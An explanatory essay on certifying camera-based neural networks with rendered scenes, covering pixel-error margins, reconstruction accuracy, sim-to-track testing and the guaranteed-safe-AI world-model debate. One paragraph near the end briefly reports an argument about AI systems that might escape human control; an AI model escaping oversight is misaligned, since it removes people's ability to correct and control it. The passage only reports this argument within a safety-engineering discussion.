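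The range S is easier to check because its parameters have names and units. The stop-sign certificate covers camera angles of up to one degree to either side. If the mount loosens and the camera points 1.5 degrees to the left, the certificate no longer applies, but the car can detect this by measuring the angle. If the measurement is accurate to 0.2 degrees, the car should stop relying on the certificate once the measured angle exceeds 0.8 degrees. No instrument measures the latent variables of a learned generator, although the recall metric of Katz and colleagues, applied to new photographs, could reveal images that the generator cannot reproduce. The validation step of Peper and colleagues has a similar purpose for models of a network's errors.

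### Adding a margin for rendering errors

A verifier can allow for small errors in the renderer by proving a stronger statement:

for all s in S and all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ e, Φ(s, p(g(s) + δ))

Here δ is an error image, and e limits the error in each pixel value. The set now consists of a pixel ball around every rendered image. If every photograph differs from its rendering by at most e per value, the certificate covers the photographs too. The renderer g still accounts for the camera movement, so the balls only have to cover the rendering error.

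In the two-pixel example, the network's output x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is always 0.5. If each pixel can be wrong by up to e, the output lies in

[0.5 − 2e, 0.5 + 2e]

and stays positive as long as e is below 0.25. In the version with 1,536 such pairs, the lower limit is 0.5 − 3,072e. The proof then requires e to be below 0.00016, about a twenty-fourth of one brightness level, which even ordinary camera noise exceeds. The tolerable error thus depends on how the network adds up its inputs, and bound propagation can calculate it for a given network.

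The worst case requires all the errors to push the output in the same direction. Errors in a rendering often have a common cause, such as a slightly wrong exposure that darkens every pixel. A network that subtracts one pixel from another cancels this kind of error, but the verifier can account for this only if it represents the error as one additional parameter instead of thousands of independent ones.

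Engineers can also remove part of a shared error beforehand. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) uses photographs from fixed camera positions, and renders of the same views from a splat scene, to fit a quadratic formula that converts the rendered colours into the camera's. The margin then has to cover only the error that remains after this conversion.

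Engineers have to measure e. If they compare 299 randomly chosen photographs with their renderings and find no pixel error above e, the counting rule lets them state with 95% confidence that at least 99% of photographs taken under the same conditions stay within that margin. They could also run the network on those 299 photographs and get the same kind of statement without any proof. But the margin is useful because it does not depend on the network, so the measurements remain valid after retraining and the same e can support certificates for many networks and properties.

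### Measured reconstruction errors

Graphics researchers usually report the accuracy of a reconstructed scene as a *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), in decibels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it corresponds to a root-mean-square error of

10^(−PSNR/20)

so 20 decibels means a typical error of 0.1 and 40 decibels means 0.01. Ji and colleagues give the PSNR of the scenes in which they computed abstract images. The table converts some of these figures into typical errors.

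| Scene | Splats, PSNR | Splats, error | NeRF, PSNR | NeRF, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street with trees | 31.1 dB | 0.028 | 22.4 dB | 0.076 |
| Airplane | 28.1 dB | 0.040 | 22.9 dB | 0.072 |
| Car | 27.0 dB | 0.045 | 20.8 dB | 0.092 |
| Truck | 24.7 dB | 0.058 | 23.5 dB | 0.067 |
| Airport | 18.8 dB | 0.114 | 20.8 dB | 0.091 |
| Garden | 18.7 dB | 0.116 | 22.2 dB | 0.078 |

Only the splat version of the street scene has a typical error below 8/255 (0.031), which is a large radius for a pixel ball. Ji and colleagues describe only the garden scene as real. Its splat version has the largest error of all, and they certified no network on that scene.

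These averages understate the margin a proof would need, because e has to cover the worst pixel. An image of 3,072 values with one completely wrong value and no other errors has a PSNR of 35 decibels, which is better than every scene in the table. Errors also tend to concentrate at edges. If the 5% of pixel values nearest to edges accounted for the entire error, the typical error there would be 0.18 for the airplane in the splat scene and 0.52 for the garden. The two-pixel proof would still hold at 0.18 but not at 0.52.

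A small error in the sign's position can cause a large error in pixel values at its edge. By the earlier calculation, the edge can be off by at most 0.045 pixels if the pixel-value error is to stay below 8/255. For a 32-pixel-wide image with a focal length of 50 pixels, this corresponds to 1.8 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres, which a careful survey of the sign could achieve. For the 1,920-pixel camera, it corresponds to a third of a millimetre.

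A single margin for all pixels is therefore unrealistic near sharp edges, at least with current reconstructions. A verifier could instead treat an uncertain position as a scene parameter, so that the error can move an edge but not add arbitrary noise. Ji and colleagues did this for two trees in the street scene. When the positions of the trees' blobs varied by 0.1, the mean gap between the upper and lower colour bounds was 0.27, compared with 0.11 in samples. At 0.2, the figures were 0.41 and 0.25. The gaps are already large for two trees, and Ji and colleagues leave accounting for inaccuracies in a whole scene to future work.

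Newer reconstructions are not obviously more accurate. *Bridging Simulation and Reality* (2025), a paper on robot manipulation, reports 21.2 decibels (a typical error of 0.087) for ordinary splats and 23.7 decibels (0.065) for flat splats. Flat splats follow surfaces more closely and give sharper object boundaries.

*Robot-Aligned 3D Gaussian Splatting for Precise Reaching with Wrist-Camera VLA Policies* (2026) compares video from a robot's wrist camera with renderings along the same path and reports a mean correlation of 0.843. If this is the usual linear correlation between pixel values, the renderings leave about 29% of the variance in the real images unexplained. The paper attributes the remaining local differences to reconstruction errors and lighting.

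Splats look more like photographs than older scene models do. *Habitat-GS* (2026), which describes a simulator for robot navigation, compares 240 splat renderings and 240 triangle-mesh renderings with real photographs, using features that neural networks extract from the images. With DINOv2 features, the distance between the renderings and the team's own photographs was 0.47 for splats and 0.77 for meshes. The comparison uses averages over groups of images, so it gives no error limit for any single image.

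### Detectors on photographs and renderings

A pixel error matters only if it changes the network's output. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) tested whether rendering errors do this by running the same networks on photographs and matching renderings. They reconstructed 111 daytime drives from the nuScenes dataset using NeuRAD, a NeRF method for street scenes. For each drive, they left some photographs out of the reconstruction and rendered the same views.

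Three of the networks detect objects such as cars and pedestrians, and the fourth, MapTRv2, draws lane markings and road edges. The score in the table is mean average precision, which rises with correct detections and falls with missed objects and false alarms. The agreement score measures how closely the detections in a rendering match those in the photograph, whether or not they are correct. A score of 100 means they are identical.

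| Network | Score on photographs | Score on renderings | Drop | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% | 71.8 |

The three detectors were tested on the same renderings, but FCOS3D lost more than twice as large a share of its score as BEVFormer. A reconstruction that is good enough for certifying one detector may therefore be useless for certifying another. The networks scored lower on renderings than on photographs, so some failed proofs in reconstructed scenes may be due to the reconstruction. Errors where the network is right on the rendering but wrong on the photograph matter more for safety. The agreement score includes these errors but does not count them separately.

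Lindström and colleagues also excluded the hardest conditions, night scenes and heavy rain, from the drives because no neural rendering method for driving could handle lens flare or spray at the time.

Training the networks further on photographs with artificial NeRF-like flaws reduced the gap, raising agreement to 80.7 for BEVFormer and 67.9 for PETR. However, PETR's score on photographs fell from 38.6 to 31.4, so engineers should check that a network's agreement hasn't risen because it performs worse.

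Verification relies on rendering views that nobody photographed, and the evidence for these views is weaker. When Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual car sideways, the retrained BEVFormer's agreement with its original detections fell from 77.4 with no shift to 68.3 at one metre and 59.5 at two. Part of this drop may be legitimate, because moving the car can hide some objects behind others. Without photographs from the new positions, nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to poor rendering.

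Image measures based on learned features tracked the agreement better than PSNR did. This is inconvenient for a proof because a verifier can easily represent all images within a given pixel error, but not all images with similar learned features.

### From the simulator to the test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulation and reality for a complete car. They scanned a test site in California, built a copy of it in a driving simulator, and used Scenic and VerifAI to search for dangerous situations. In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, pausing partway. They varied when the pedestrian starts, how far the pedestrian walks before stopping, and how long the pause lasts. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

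About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team repeated two of the unsafe cases and five safe ones on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Same result on the track | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 24–91% |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 14 | 93.3% | 68–99.8% |

The intervals are wide, and they assume independent runs, although the 23 runs repeat only seven cases. The team also deliberately chose some cases far from any failure, so the percentages do not apply to arbitrary scenes. The simulator was still clearly informative. If it had no predictive value and the runs were independent, there would be a less than 1% chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs falling among these eight.

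Individual runs varied a lot. In one case, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in the first track run. In another, it ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown.

Fremont and colleagues also measured how far the car's real path deviated from its simulated one at the worst moment. They used the *Skorokhod distance*, which counts a deviation of one metre or a delay of one second as 1. If engineers could prove an upper limit on this distance, any property that holds in simulation by a margin larger than the limit would also hold in reality, as with the pixel margin for images. In four track runs, the average distance to repeated simulations was between 5 and 11. The safest of the seven chosen cases exceeded the required 2.5 metres by 3.45 metres in simulation,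 which is less than any of these averages, so no guarantee would have carried over. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulation is not yet accurate enough for guarantees about the real car.

The study provides little evidence about camera images, because the car's software detected obstacles with a laser scanner. The one collision did follow a perception failure, in which the software missed the pedestrian for at least a second. Of the other five unsafe runs, the team attributes four to planning and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path.

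More runs would take a lot of time. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario, and the team could do about 25 runs in another half day. At that speed, the 299 safe runs needed to show a failure rate below 1% would take 12 half days for one scenario at one intersection.

### Guarantees that rest on a world model

The dispute over renderers is a special case of a wider one about whether a proof about a model can make a real system safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee, which would have three parts: a *world model* of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the model. For a perception network, these correspond to the renderer with its range of scenes, the property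 Φ, and the network verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Learned image generators belong at Level 1, which covers trained black-box simulators. Level 3 requires a model that human experts have fully audited, a standard that a small triangle scene could meet. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a *sound abstraction* of physical laws. For a camera, this would mean that the abstract image contains every photograph the laws of optics allow in the modelled situation. None of the renderers discussed so far has such a proof.

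At Level 5 there is no world model, and the specification must hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers may want to model sensors this rigorously. This may work for a sensor's electronics, but not for a statement such as "the network recognises the stop sign". Girard-Satabin and colleagues pointed out that such a statement needs a model to define which images show a stop sign.

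In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson objects that nobody can prove a model of the physical world accurate. A proof can derive the colour of a pixel from the position of a sign, but someone has to measure that position, and measurements have errors and go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this point, noting that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough, because safety also depends on starting conditions that physics alone cannot supply.

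They had already responded to a related objection, that the world is too complex to model accurately. One response is to include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A camera that takes 30 images per second takes 1,800 in a minute. If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee for that minute is 84%, and if ε is one in a million, it is 99.8%. But ε has to be established by measurement, and by the counting rule, showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million photographs without a mismatch. Even with a rigorous proof, the guarantee for the real system is limited by these measurements.

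Another response, from Dalrymple and colleagues, concerns AI systems that might escape human control. They argue that such a system would be dangerous because it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this ability would show that accurate models of the world are possible. The argument does not help with perception networks, because a sign classifier can cause an accident by misreading one sign in fog even if nobody can model fog accurately.

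Their most general response is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing assumes that future conditions will resemble the test conditions. This assumption can fail, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. The response is correct, but a test on photographs does not need to assume that a renderer is accurate. A proof with a renderer is worth this extra assumption if it covers scenes that engineers cannot photograph in sufficient numbers and if measurements support the renderer's accuracy for those scenes.

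Engineers have long relied on models that nobody has proved accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better civil engineering theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge builders can allow for errors in the theory by making a beam stronger than it requires. The margin e serves the same purpose for a camera, but the errors measured for photorealistic street scenes are still too large for most networks to tolerate. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for these scenes. It is weaker for a flat sign at a surveyed position in controlled light, because the model needs few assumptions and engineers can check each one.

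### Evidence for aviation regulators

Aviation regulators have to decide which assumptions of this kind to accept. The US Federal Aviation Administration published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. That year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued the second version of its guidance for Level 1 and 2 machine-learning applications, which assist people or work with them.

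These recommendations led Durand and colleagues to test their method on a runway classifier. The classifier only informs the pilot, who decides whether to continue the approach or go around. The pilot can still look out of the window if the classifier is wrong.

Durand and colleagues argue that regulated industries need formal guarantees under foreseeable operating conditions. They have a commercial interest in this view, since two of them work for the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and two for Safe Intelligence, which verifies neural networks. They say their method can support certification but do not claim that a regulator has accepted this kind of certificate as evidence. This network would not be a strong candidate for such acceptance, because the method certified so few of its runway images.

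An applicant using such a certificate would first have to relate S to the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a landing camera, these would include the permitted approach paths, runways, light and weather. Durand and colleagues vary one camera parameter at a time and assume a flat scene, a known lens and no obstructions, so their certificates cover a small part of such a domain. The applicant would need other evidence for the rest, including photographs from real approaches to check the assumed image geometry. The formula does not model rain, glare or darkness, so the applicant would also need tests in those conditions.
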